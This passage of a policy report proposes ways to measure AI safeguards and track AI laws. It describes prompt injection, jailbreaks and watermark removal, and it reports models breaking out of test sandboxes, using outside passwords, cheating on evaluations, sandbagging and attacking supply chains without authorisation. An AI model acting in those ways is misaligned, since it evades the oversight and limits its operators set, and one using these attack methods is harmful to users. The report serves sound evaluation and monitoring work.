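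"Unlearning", which means training a model to lose dangerous knowledge, shows why a measure may have to move down. The second Key Update reports that researchers had some success with it, but that others could restore the knowledge in open-weight models by retraining them on fewer than 100 examples. Bengio and colleagues add that even versions designed to resist this withstand only a few hundred steps of retraining. Unlearning should therefore go back to "idea" as a lasting protection for open-weight models. Removing texts about biological threats before training looks more promising. In one experiment, it made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than methods applied after training did. It would count as a laboratory result on that experiment alone.

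A single successful attack should not be enough to move a measure down, or hardly any safeguard would keep its grade. The body needs a fixed rule, such as moving a measure down if a public attack that takes few resources still works after 90 days.

### Two complete records

Records for safeguards and laws can have the same fields, although laws go through different stages. The legal example is SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026.

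| Field | Output filters against biological misuse | Legal duty to publish a frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Number | T-001 | P-001 |
| Type | Technical measure, deployment stage | Policy response, state law |
| What it is | A program checks a model's answer and blocks instructions for making or spreading dangerous pathogens | The developer must publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it |
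| Risk | A novice gets help with a biological weapon | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control |
| How it should work | The dangerous answer never reaches the user | Outsiders can compare the developer's promises with its conduct, and the state can fine it |
| Who must act | Companies that run closed models for users | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations |
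| What it misses | Open-weight models, whose users can switch the filter off | Developers below either threshold |
| Status | Use in a product | In force |
| Evidence of effect | None published | Too early to judge |
| Known weaknesses | Needs extra computing power, and skilled attackers can get past it | Frameworks vary widely and often don't link their thresholds to real-world harm |
| What would change the status | Data on harm prevented, or a cheap attack that nobody fixes | Repeal, a court ruling, or an amendment to the duty |
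| Next check | In six months, or after a serious failure | In a year, or after a legal change |

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that their new models could help someone make a biological weapon. According to the second Key Update, they responded with stronger protections, including real-time monitoring. Bengio and colleagues, citing independent tests by the UK AI Security Institute, report that developers have greatly increased the effort needed to break safeguards, though experts still manage it. The grade therefore applies to the claim that filters make misuse harder, since nobody has shown that they make it impossible.

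Filters against biological misuse may never reach the last stage, because biological attacks are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that the filters work. Records of serious attempts that a filter stopped would be a reasonable substitute, if companies shared them.

At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, before the law took effect, so counting frameworks in the law's record would credit it with work that companies had done voluntarily. Better evidence of the law's effect would be a developer that published its first framework because of the law, or one that kept a promise it would otherwise have dropped.

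### How the table shows a gap

To find gaps, staff should write down the risks first and then look for measures against each one. A table that starts from the measures can only contain risks that somebody is already working on. The grades in the example below are provisional and draw on the 2026 editions of the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus.

| Risk | Built into the model | Added to the product | In wider society |
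|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse of a closed model | Training to refuse (use in a product) | Output filters (use in a product) | Screening of DNA orders (in use, effect on AI-assisted attacks unclear) |
| Biological misuse of an open-weight model | Filtering of training data (laboratory result) | None that users cannot remove | Screening of DNA orders (as above) |
| An AI system that hides harmful aims | Checks of the model's inner workings (laboratory result, already in use) | Monitoring of its written reasoning (laboratory result, already in use) | None found |

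Only the first row has mature measures at every stage that a developer controls. Protection in the second row depends entirely on one promising laboratory method and on companies that sell DNA. No measure in the third row has advanced beyond a laboratory result, although developers already rely on some of them.

The table has to show whether an empty cell means that nobody has found a measure, that nobody has looked, or that no measure of that kind could work. The Safety Report's table of resilience measures, for example, has rows for general measures, biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and AI-generated content and manipulation. It has no row for loss of control, so readers can't tell from the table whether no specific measures against it exist or the writers left them out.

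Each cell should also show how many of the relevant developers use the measure, because people may still be at risk even when a row is full. Bengio and colleagues describe the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse images as comparatively mature, yet such incidents have greatly increased. They blame a lack of common standards and adoption, as well as safeguards that users can easily remove.

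## Measuring whether technical safeguards work and improve

Two filters can be at the same stage of maturity and still fail at very different rates. To see how well a safeguard works, and whether it works better than last year, a tracking body needs indicators that it can measure repeatedly. Researchers and AI companies already publish some suitable numbers, but few of them designed their tests for comparison over time. A tracking body could start with five quantities:

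| Indicator | What it counts | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that get past the safeguard | Attempts allowed, skill of the attackers, date |
| Expert hours | Working time a skilled tester needs to defeat the safeguard | Hours spent by testers who failed |
| Wrongful refusals | Share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks | Attack success rate of the same version |
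| Watermark detection and removal | Share of marked items that a detector finds, before and after someone tries to remove the mark | Share of unmarked items that it flags by mistake |
| Coverage | Share of deployed models that carry the safeguard | Number of models for which nobody knows |

A safeguard can do well on one indicator and badly on another. For example, a chatbot that declined every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

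### Attack success rates

Many of the published figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. If the attack works, an assistant asked to summarise emails might forward a bank statement to a stranger.

The Safety Report's second Key Update (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) charted how often prompt injection attacks succeeded within ten attempts against major models released from April 2024 to July 2025, shortly after each model's release. The success rate fell over time, but skilled attackers still succeeded about half the time. The fall is weak evidence of a trend because it was slight, the figures came from developers, and the update took them from a document by Anthropic, one of the companies compared. Each point also represents a different model, so the trend depends partly on which companies released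 models during that period.

A larger data set comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

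The organisers hid the models' names so that participants could not pick targets by reputation. But participants could still switch freely between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. A success rate from an open competition therefore depends partly on who takes part.

The newest figures come from a fixed test of prompt injection called the IPI benchmark. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduced these results in July:

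| Developer | Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Anthropic's rate more than halved between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and the company later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the same test. OpenAI's rate hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An industry average would hide both facts, which is a good reason to publish results for each developer.

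### What "half within ten attempts" means

It is tempting to convert a figure for ten attempts into a figure for one, so as to compare it with other tests. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability (1 − *p*)^10. Therefore:

chance of at least one success in ten attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

If that chance is 50%, then (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5 and *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067, or about 6.7% per attempt. By the same formula, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time.

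But the attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, though a safeguard that blocks one attack will usually block close variants of it, and some targets are harder than others. A 50% success rate within ten attempts is therefore compatible with an average success rate per attempt of anywhere from 5% to 50%. The average is 50% if every attempt succeeds against half the targets and none succeeds against the other half, in which case the success rate would still be 50% after a thousand attempts. The average is 5% if exactly one of the ten attempts succeeds against each of half the targets and none succeeds against the rest.

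Real results show how far off the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks in an earlier Gray Swan test:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is roughly right for ten attempts and badly wrong for 100. A tracking body should therefore measure the rate at several numbers of attempts rather than calculate one rate from another. It also has to name the test whenever it reports a rate. Opus 4.5 failed in 4.7% of single attempts here and in 0.5% of attempts in the competition. Both tests came from Gray Swan, but they differed in their attacks, attackers and definition of success.

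### Hours of expert effort

When a safeguard blocks almost every known attack, a more useful measure is how long an expert takes to find a new one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the best data on this. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that works for a range of harmful requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers took ten minutes to defeat the first system's protection against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second system took them over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new attack.

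This is real progress, but the comparison covers only two systems in one of the best-defended areas. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and some recent systems still fell to simple, widely known attacks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. The tracker should therefore publish a separate "expert hours" figure for each kind of harm and each system, because a single national or global figure would mean very little.

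In June 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak for its new model Claude Fable 5, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ten minutes and seven hours, which are the times government testers took to succeed. The 1,000 hours are the combined time that Anthropic's own testers and outside bounty hunters spent without succeeding.

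A fixed budget would make such results comparable. The body could hire ten testers of similar skill, give each 40 hours per system, and publish how many succeed. Even if all ten failed, the chance that a similar tester would succeed could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26).

Automation could also make expert hours a misleading measure of how strong safeguards are. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers adopt such tools, breaking safeguards will take fewer human hours even if the safeguards are as strong as before. The tracker should therefore record testers' hours and computing costs separately.

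Some jailbreaks also matter much more than others. The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had only uncovered software flaws that several weaker models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, but it made a fair point that the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is.

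Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many different harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone can find out about it. A tracking body could use the same criteria, as long as people outside the affected company give the scores.

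### Wrongful refusals

Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. Someone who saw only the block rate would conclude that the product had improved, but many programmers would say it had got worse.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varies widely between users, since most people never ask about biology or hacking, while a biologist may trigger the filter every day. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a journalist asked Fable "What is protein?" and the system passed the question to a weaker model. Fable answered normally about a day later, so the tracker has to record the date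 of each test as well as the name of the model.

The number of blocked requests shows very little about how many were blocked by mistake. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will block 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocks are mistakes.

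For the same reason, a fall in the number of blocks is hard to interpret. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, this is good news for users, but blocks could also fall because the filter misses more attacks or because users have stopped making requests that would be blocked.

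The tracker can check whether a safeguard has improved by using a fixed set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, written by people such as biology teachers, nurses and security engineers. It would send these requests to every product each year, keep them private, and publish the share that each product blocks alongside that product's attack success rate. If both figures fall, the safeguard has improved. If one falls and the other rises, the developer has probably only made the filter stricter or looser.

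### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in AI-generated text, images or sound that a detector can recognise. Bengio and colleagues report that people can remove or forge watermarks with fairly simple processing, but give no rates. A tracking body would need to know what share of marked items the detector finds in at least three cases: when nobody has altered them, after everyday changes such as cropping or compression, and after someone has tried to remove the mark.

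The last figure depends heavily on the attack used. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), by Xuandong Zhao and colleagues, presents a method that removed one watermark from 93–99% of images. Older methods had removed the same watermark from at most 3%. A monitor that had tested only the older methods would have concluded that the watermark was almost impossible to remove.

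Wrongly identifying genuine content as AI-generated can also do harm. If a detector flags a real photograph of a war crime, or someone adds a forged watermark to it, the perpetrators can dismiss the evidence as fake. The tracker should therefore also publish how often each detector flags unmarked items and how often testers manage to forge the mark.

### The share of models that carry a safeguard

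No international body regularly publishes a count of how many deployed models have a given safeguard, but UK AISI's findings suggest that coverage is very uneven. The institute attributes most of the variation between systems to how much effort companies put into safeguards and which products they give the best ones.

Coverage could be defined as the share of models above a certain level of ability, available to the public on 1 January, for which an outsider has confirmed that the safeguard is switched on. For example, if testers check 20 such models for filters and find working ones in 12, none in five, and cannot tell for three, coverage is 60%, with 15% unknown. The body should also report how many people use the covered models.

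Coverage can fall without any company removing a safeguard. UK AISI notes that the cost of building a model with a given ability has dropped quickly. More developers will therefore cross any fixed threshold each year, and many of the newcomers will have smaller safety teams. If the number of models above the threshold grows from 20 to 40 and the number with filters grows from 12 to 18, coverage falls from 60% to 45%. The tracker should publish both counts so that readers can see why coverage changed.

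The tracker should list open-weight models separately, because for them the count describes only the version that the developer released.

### Linking an old test to a new one

Security tests go out of date quickly, so the organisers of the prompt injection competition plan to update it every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. But if all the scenarios and models change at once, it will be hard to tell which caused a change in the success rate. The organisers could solve this by testing at least one model on both the old and new scenarios.

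Suppose attackers succeed against model B 30% of the time on the old test and 50% on the new one. Testers have tried a later model, C, only on the new test, where attackers succeed 40% of the time. How would C have done on the old test?

The simplest method assumes that the two tests always differ by the same ratio:

C on the old test = 40% × (30% ÷ 50%) = 24%

This can produce impossible results, such as a score of 117% on the new test for a model that scored 70% on the old one (70% × 50 ÷ 30).

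Statisticians often prefer to work with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. B's odds are 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43 on the old test and 50 ÷ 50 = 1 on the new one, so moving to the old test multiplies the odds by 0.43. C's odds on the new test are 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67, so its estimated odds on the old test are 0.67 × 0.43 = 0.29, which is a success rate of 0.29 ÷ 1.29, or about 22%. This is called the log-odds method because multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to their logarithm. It never gives a success rate above 100%.

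The difference between 24% and 22% is small compared with the other sources of error. If testers tried 200 separate attacks on C, its 40% score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points from chance alone. A larger problem is that B may not be typical. If another shared model, D, scores 36% on the old test and 45% on the new one, the ratio method gives C a score of 32% (40% × 36 ÷ 45). The body should use several shared models from different developers and publish the range of estimates.

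Open-weight models are convenient for this purpose because the body can keep an exact copy for years. A company can withdraw a closed model. It can also change the model's filters overnight without renaming the model, as Anthropic's quick repairs to Fable 5 show.

### What breaks a series

A safeguard that scores well in tests can still fail against new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers have easily defeated defences whose developers had reported a 0% attack success rate. Scores also depend on how the test is run. The testing company Promptfoo found that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first, but 78.5% of the time when attackers could continue over several exchanges, according to the news site VentureBeat. The tracker could keep half of its attacks the same each year, replace the other half, and publish the two results separately. If the success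 rate stays flat for the old attacks and rises for the new ones, attackers are improving faster than the safeguards.

Developers may also train their models on the attacks used to test them. Dziemian and colleagues kept most of the successful attacks out of public view, but gave each developer those that had worked on its own models. This helps developers repair weaknesses, but a better score on the same attacks next year could come from narrow repairs and be weak evidence of resistance to other attacks. A monitor can check for this by withholding some attacks from everyone. If a new model fails against 2% of the attacks its developer has seen and 8% of equally difficult unseen ones, the 8% is the better estimate of its vulnerability to new attacks.

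As models improve, a test may become too easy to measure further progress. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's results, reports that on Gray Swan's older test, attackers succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview in 0.1% of single attempts and almost never within 100 attempts. No later model could do noticeably better on that test. But on the newer IPI benchmark, attackers still succeeded against Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, 2.6% of the time within 15 attempts.

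More capable models aren't necessarily better protected, so each new model needs its own tests. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks, differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The same failure rate can also become more dangerous when agents can do more, because an agent that can move money does more damage when it obeys a hidden instruction than one that can only summarise emails.

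Some models notice that they are being tested. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and most of the tasks could not be solved without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This decline may overstate the improvement in safety, because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than earlier Claude models did. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

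A tracker should publish how often a model says it suspects a test, and report the main result separately for runs with and without that suspicion. Suppose a model voices suspicion in 40% of runs, and breaks the rules in 1% of those runs and 6% of the others. The overall rate is 4%, but the rate in real use is probably closer to 6%. Splitting the result only partly solves the problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

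Models can also cheat on tests, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An automatic score cannot show how a model got its result, so people need to read a sample of the records from each test.

Even a well-run laboratory test may not predict what happens in real use. Attackers in the competition could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely have this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the competition's attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not an estimate of how often real attacks happen. UK AISI points out that when a model complies with a dangerous request, the answer may still be wrong or too difficult for a beginner to use. To find out whether laboratory scores predict real-world results, the body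 would have to compare them with incidents over several years. If products with better scores do not suffer fewer successful attacks for the same amount of use, the test needs replacing.

### Alignment and interpretability

Failure is easy to define for a filter against bioweapons, which fails when it lets a dangerous answer through. It is much harder to define for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, including when nobody is watching. Nobody can list every way a system's aims could be wrong, and a harmful aim might appear only in rare situations. Neither alignment nor interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has an agreed indicator.

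Tests of single behaviours are the nearest substitute, but they can show opposite trends. While Anthropic's models were breaking out of the sandbox less often, UK AISI found that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. These findings do not contradict each other, because they come from different tests of different companies' models, but they show why a tracker should not treat any one behaviour as a measure of alignment as a whole.

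Scoring rules can also be wrong. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that some of Anthropic's scores for harmless behaviour had slipped in the new version, and suspected that the model was often right and the scoring rules wrong. A tracking body can partly guard against this by storing the models' answers. When it changes its scoring rules, it can regrade the old answers to see how much of the change in scores comes from the rules.

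The most promising way to measure progress in interpretability is to plant a known problem in a model and see whether researchers can find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams who did not know the aim to investigate. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's inner workings or training data, did not. A tracker could repeat this every year with new planted aims and publish the share that teams find within a fixed time.

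UK AISI has tried something similar with sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Researchers instructed models to sandbag and then looked for signs of it. In small models, probes that read a model's internal activity worked on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read only its written output got worse as tasks became harder. Both were less accurate with a larger model and a more complex task. A tracker could publish the share of sandbagging that each method catches at a fixed rate of false alarms, since otherwise a probe that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

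Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. A model told to sandbag might work differently internally from one that has learned to do it without instructions, and UK AISI had not detected any model sandbagging on purpose without instructions. In November 2026 UK AISI also published a case study of how testers' choice of attacks can make a monitoring tool look more reliable than it is.

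### Using expert judgement where no test exists

When nobody can yet measure a safeguard's effect, the body can use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for estimates. It should put these estimates in a separate table from test results, because expert opinion is weaker evidence than a test.

Each question needs an answer that will eventually be clear to everyone. "Is interpretability improving?" is too vague. A better question is, "What is the probability that by the end of 2027 at least three out of four independent teams will find a hidden aim planted in a leading model within two weeks?" Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers then circulate the answers without names, the experts discuss them, and everyone answers again in private. This reduces the influence of the most famous expert. The body publishes the median estimate and the spread, even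 when the experts disagree.

Elicitation is also useful for risks that involve several steps. The US nuclear regulator's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of a severe accident by splitting it into smaller events and estimating each one, and Jackson and colleagues took it as an inspiration for modelling AI risk. Experts might judge that there is a 5% chance that a company uses a model with a hidden harmful aim, a 30% chance that monitoring then misses it for a month, and a 10% chance that the model then gains access to outside systems. The numbers are invented, but together they give:

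0.05 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0015, or 0.15%

If better monitoring cuts the second figure to 15%, the total halves. The body can then show which safeguard the experts think has improved, and testers can look for evidence on that step. The calculation covers only the path the experts described. Jackson and colleagues note that methods from nuclear safety assume engineers can list the main ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for AI systems.

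They also warn that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts. An expert is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) describes a way to check this. The organisers include questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn, and ask experts for ranges that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. About 18 out of 20 such ranges should be right. An expert who gets only ten right is overconfident and should count for less in the combined estimate.

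There are plenty of AI questions for such checks, because test results arrive every few months. However, someone who predicts benchmark scores well may be no better than others at judging a catastrophe that has never happened. Employees of AI companies know the most about some safeguards but have a stake in the answer, so the body should publish their estimates separately from everyone else's. It should also ask many of the same people every year. If a third of the panel changes and the estimate drops from 30% to 20%, comparing the answers of people who took part in both years will show whether opinions changed or only the membership did.

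## Following policies from announcement to effect

Laws take longer to evaluate than technical safeguards such as filters, which a tester can attack in an afternoon to count their failures. A law can stall in parliament, at the regulator or at the companies it covers before it prevents any harm. In May 2024 Colorado's governor signed an Artificial Intelligence Act against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, housing and medical care. A year later legislators tried to narrow it and ended up postponing its main compliance dates to mid-2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics. A list of enacted laws would have included the act for about two years while no company had to follow it.

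### Seven stages, each with a date

A tracker can avoid this mistake by recording when a policy reached each stage, and on what evidence:

| Stage | What it means | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Somebody has published a text they want adopted | Bill, draft rule, company announcement |
| Adopted | Whoever has the authority has approved it | Signed law, published company policy |
| In force | The duties apply now | Start date has passed and no court has suspended it |
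| Implemented | The people with duties carry them out | Inspections, published test results, penalties |
| Effective | Harm is lower than it would otherwise be | Comparison with places or companies without the policy |
| Weakened | Its scope, duties or enforcement have shrunk | Amendment, court order, later start date |
| Withdrawn | It no longer applies | Repeal, or a new version without the promise |

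The last two stages can follow any of the others. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) records that in 2024 a federal judge blocked a California law on election deepfakes two weeks after the governor signed it. The Trump administration revoked a 2023 executive order that included reporting requirements for developers of advanced models.

A policy can also become narrower before it is adopted. Texas passed its Responsible AI Governance Act in 2025, after legislators removed most of the duties that the original bill would have placed on private companies. A tracker that stores only the final text would not show this change, so it should also keep the first published version.

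### How the existing trackers collect policies

The OECD relies on government officials, whom it calls national contact points, to submit and update their countries' policies through a survey. *Guidance to National Contact Points contributing to the OECD database*, which describes this process, counts over 800 initiatives from 69 countries. *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* counts over 1,300 in the redesigned database, from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Some of this growth comes from the OECD's wider search, so it doesn't show how much faster governments are acting. Officials also have more reason to add a new programme than to report that an old one has lapsed.

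The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), built by researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities, collects documents that address AI "directly and substantively". It excludes the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, but would include official guidance on applying that act to biased AI. One person reads each document and decides which of 77 codes for risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives and economic sectors apply to it. A second person checks the result.

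Arnold, Schiff and colleagues tested this procedure in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* by giving 21 documents to two separate pairs of coders. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the pairs scored 0.83 overall, but only 0.43 on the least reliable code. A monitoring body should publish such figures for every code and avoid basing indicators on the least reliable ones.

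AGORA is a poor sample of the world's AI policies. In July 2024, 140 of its 168 fully coded documents were US federal laws and regulations, or parts of them. It has since grown to about 1,000 documents, still mostly from the US federal government and often proposals, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*. The Repository used a language model to sort the documents and found that only 43% of those written as binding law had been enacted, while 46% were defunct and the rest were still proposals.

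Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for AGORA says that real-time updates and comparisons of successive versions of a bill are not priorities. Digital Policy Alert, which covers more than 50 markets, is better suited to monitoring. It follows each policy as a series of events over its life, as Fritz and Giardini (2025) explain in *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook*. Users can also separate binding policies from non-binding ones, and implemented policies from the rest.

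Digital Policy Alert's labels still need careful reading. Its entry *United Nations General Assembly resolution on Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* has the status "adopted" and lists the UN's member states as "implementers", including the United States, which later voted against appointing the Panel's members. The "implementers" field seems to record which governments a text covers, whether or not they have acted on it.

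### Where the counts disagree

Stanford's AI Index reports how many AI laws each country has passed since 2016. Its 2025 edition searched the legislation of 114 countries for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found 204 laws in 39 of them. The 2026 edition covers only the G20 and takes its data from Digital Policy Alert. A cumulative count of enacted laws should never fall, but several did:

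| Country | Laws passed 2016–2024 (2025 edition) | Laws passed 2016–2025 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that its method has changed. Someone who compared the two editions but missed the footnote might think that Russia had repealed 15 laws. China's figure is also misleading, because it counts only bills passed into law, while the Chinese government regulates AI largely through agency rules, such as those requiring labels on AI-generated content.

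Trackers also divide laws differently. The AI Index counts a large law once, however many AI provisions it contains. AGORA splits the annual US defence act into separate records for its AI sections, so the act adds one to the AI Index total and several to AGORA's. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the newer Stanford figures, notes that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones.

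The trackers also rely on one another. The AI Index now depends on Digital Policy Alert, MIT's analysis depends on AGORA, and AGORA's staff search the OECD's database for policies to add. A policy that appears in all of them may therefore have come from a single source.

An international body could use these databases to find policies instead of producing another count of policies. It could then track perhaps 50 specific duties itself, such as "must report serious incidents" or "must test before release". Duties are easier to compare between countries than laws, and the body can check whether anyone carries them out.

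### The main binding rules in December 2026

| Place | Main rules for advanced AI | Stage | What would show implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act: providers of general-purpose models must meet transparency duties, and those with the riskiest models must assess and reduce the risks | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Investigations and corrections by the European Commission |
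| California | SB 53: large developers must publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 | Evidence that developers follow their frameworks |
| New York | RAISE Act: similar duties for large developers | Adopted in December 2025, due to apply from January 2027 | Nothing yet |
| China | Labels on AI-generated content, and security assessments for many public chatbots | In force | Share of AI-generated content that carries a label |
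| South Korea | Framework act on AI development and trust | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines | Enforcement after the grace period |

Policies that are "in force" can differ in how they are enforced and which risks they address. South Korean companies have duties but no immediate prospect of a fine, while companies in the EU can be fined. China's labelling rules address deception and California's law addresses catastrophic misuse, so they belong under different risks.

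The United States has no comparable federal law. Members of Congress proposed 221 AI-related bills in 2024, up from 171 in 2023, and passed four, according to Stanford HAI. The states passed 131 AI laws in 2024 and 150 in 2025. In December 2025 the White House ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A tracker should therefore monitor lawsuits against California's and New York's AI laws as closely as amendments to them. It can ignore most federal bills until a committee has approved them.

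### What companies have promised

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025 to at least 12, according to the Safety Report's second Key Update.

The legal blog Inside Privacy, summarising the 2026 Safety Report, gives a similar figure of 12, but for companies "publishing or updating" such documents in 2025. That figure combines companies that revised an old framework with those that wrote their first. A tracker should count first publications and revisions separately.

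Researchers have scored both the frameworks and companies' conduct. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the content of 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52%.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues assessed whether 16 companies had kept eight commitments they made in 2023. They broke each commitment into smaller requirements and gave points for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on this.

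A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Some of those companies may guard their weights well and say nothing about it, partly because details could help thieves. The tracker should therefore use separate labels for "broke the promise" and "no public evidence".

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence from public documents and a company survey, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign US letter grades. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. In the July edition, OpenAI received a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and two Chinese developers an F.

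This apparent progress is uncertain because the July edition used 33 indicators and covered only seven companies. A company can also improve its grade by publishing more, answering the survey or behaving better. The Index is therefore more useful for comparing companies at one time than for measuring change.

### Why withdrawals belong in the record

In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The new framework also added promises, including one to publish regular reports on risk.

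A count of frameworks would have shown no change, because Anthropic had one before and after. A compliance study could even have shown an improvement, because Anthropic could no longer violate the commitment it had removed. Governments that had relied on a pause needed to know that Anthropic had dropped this commitment, whether or not its argument for doing so was sound.

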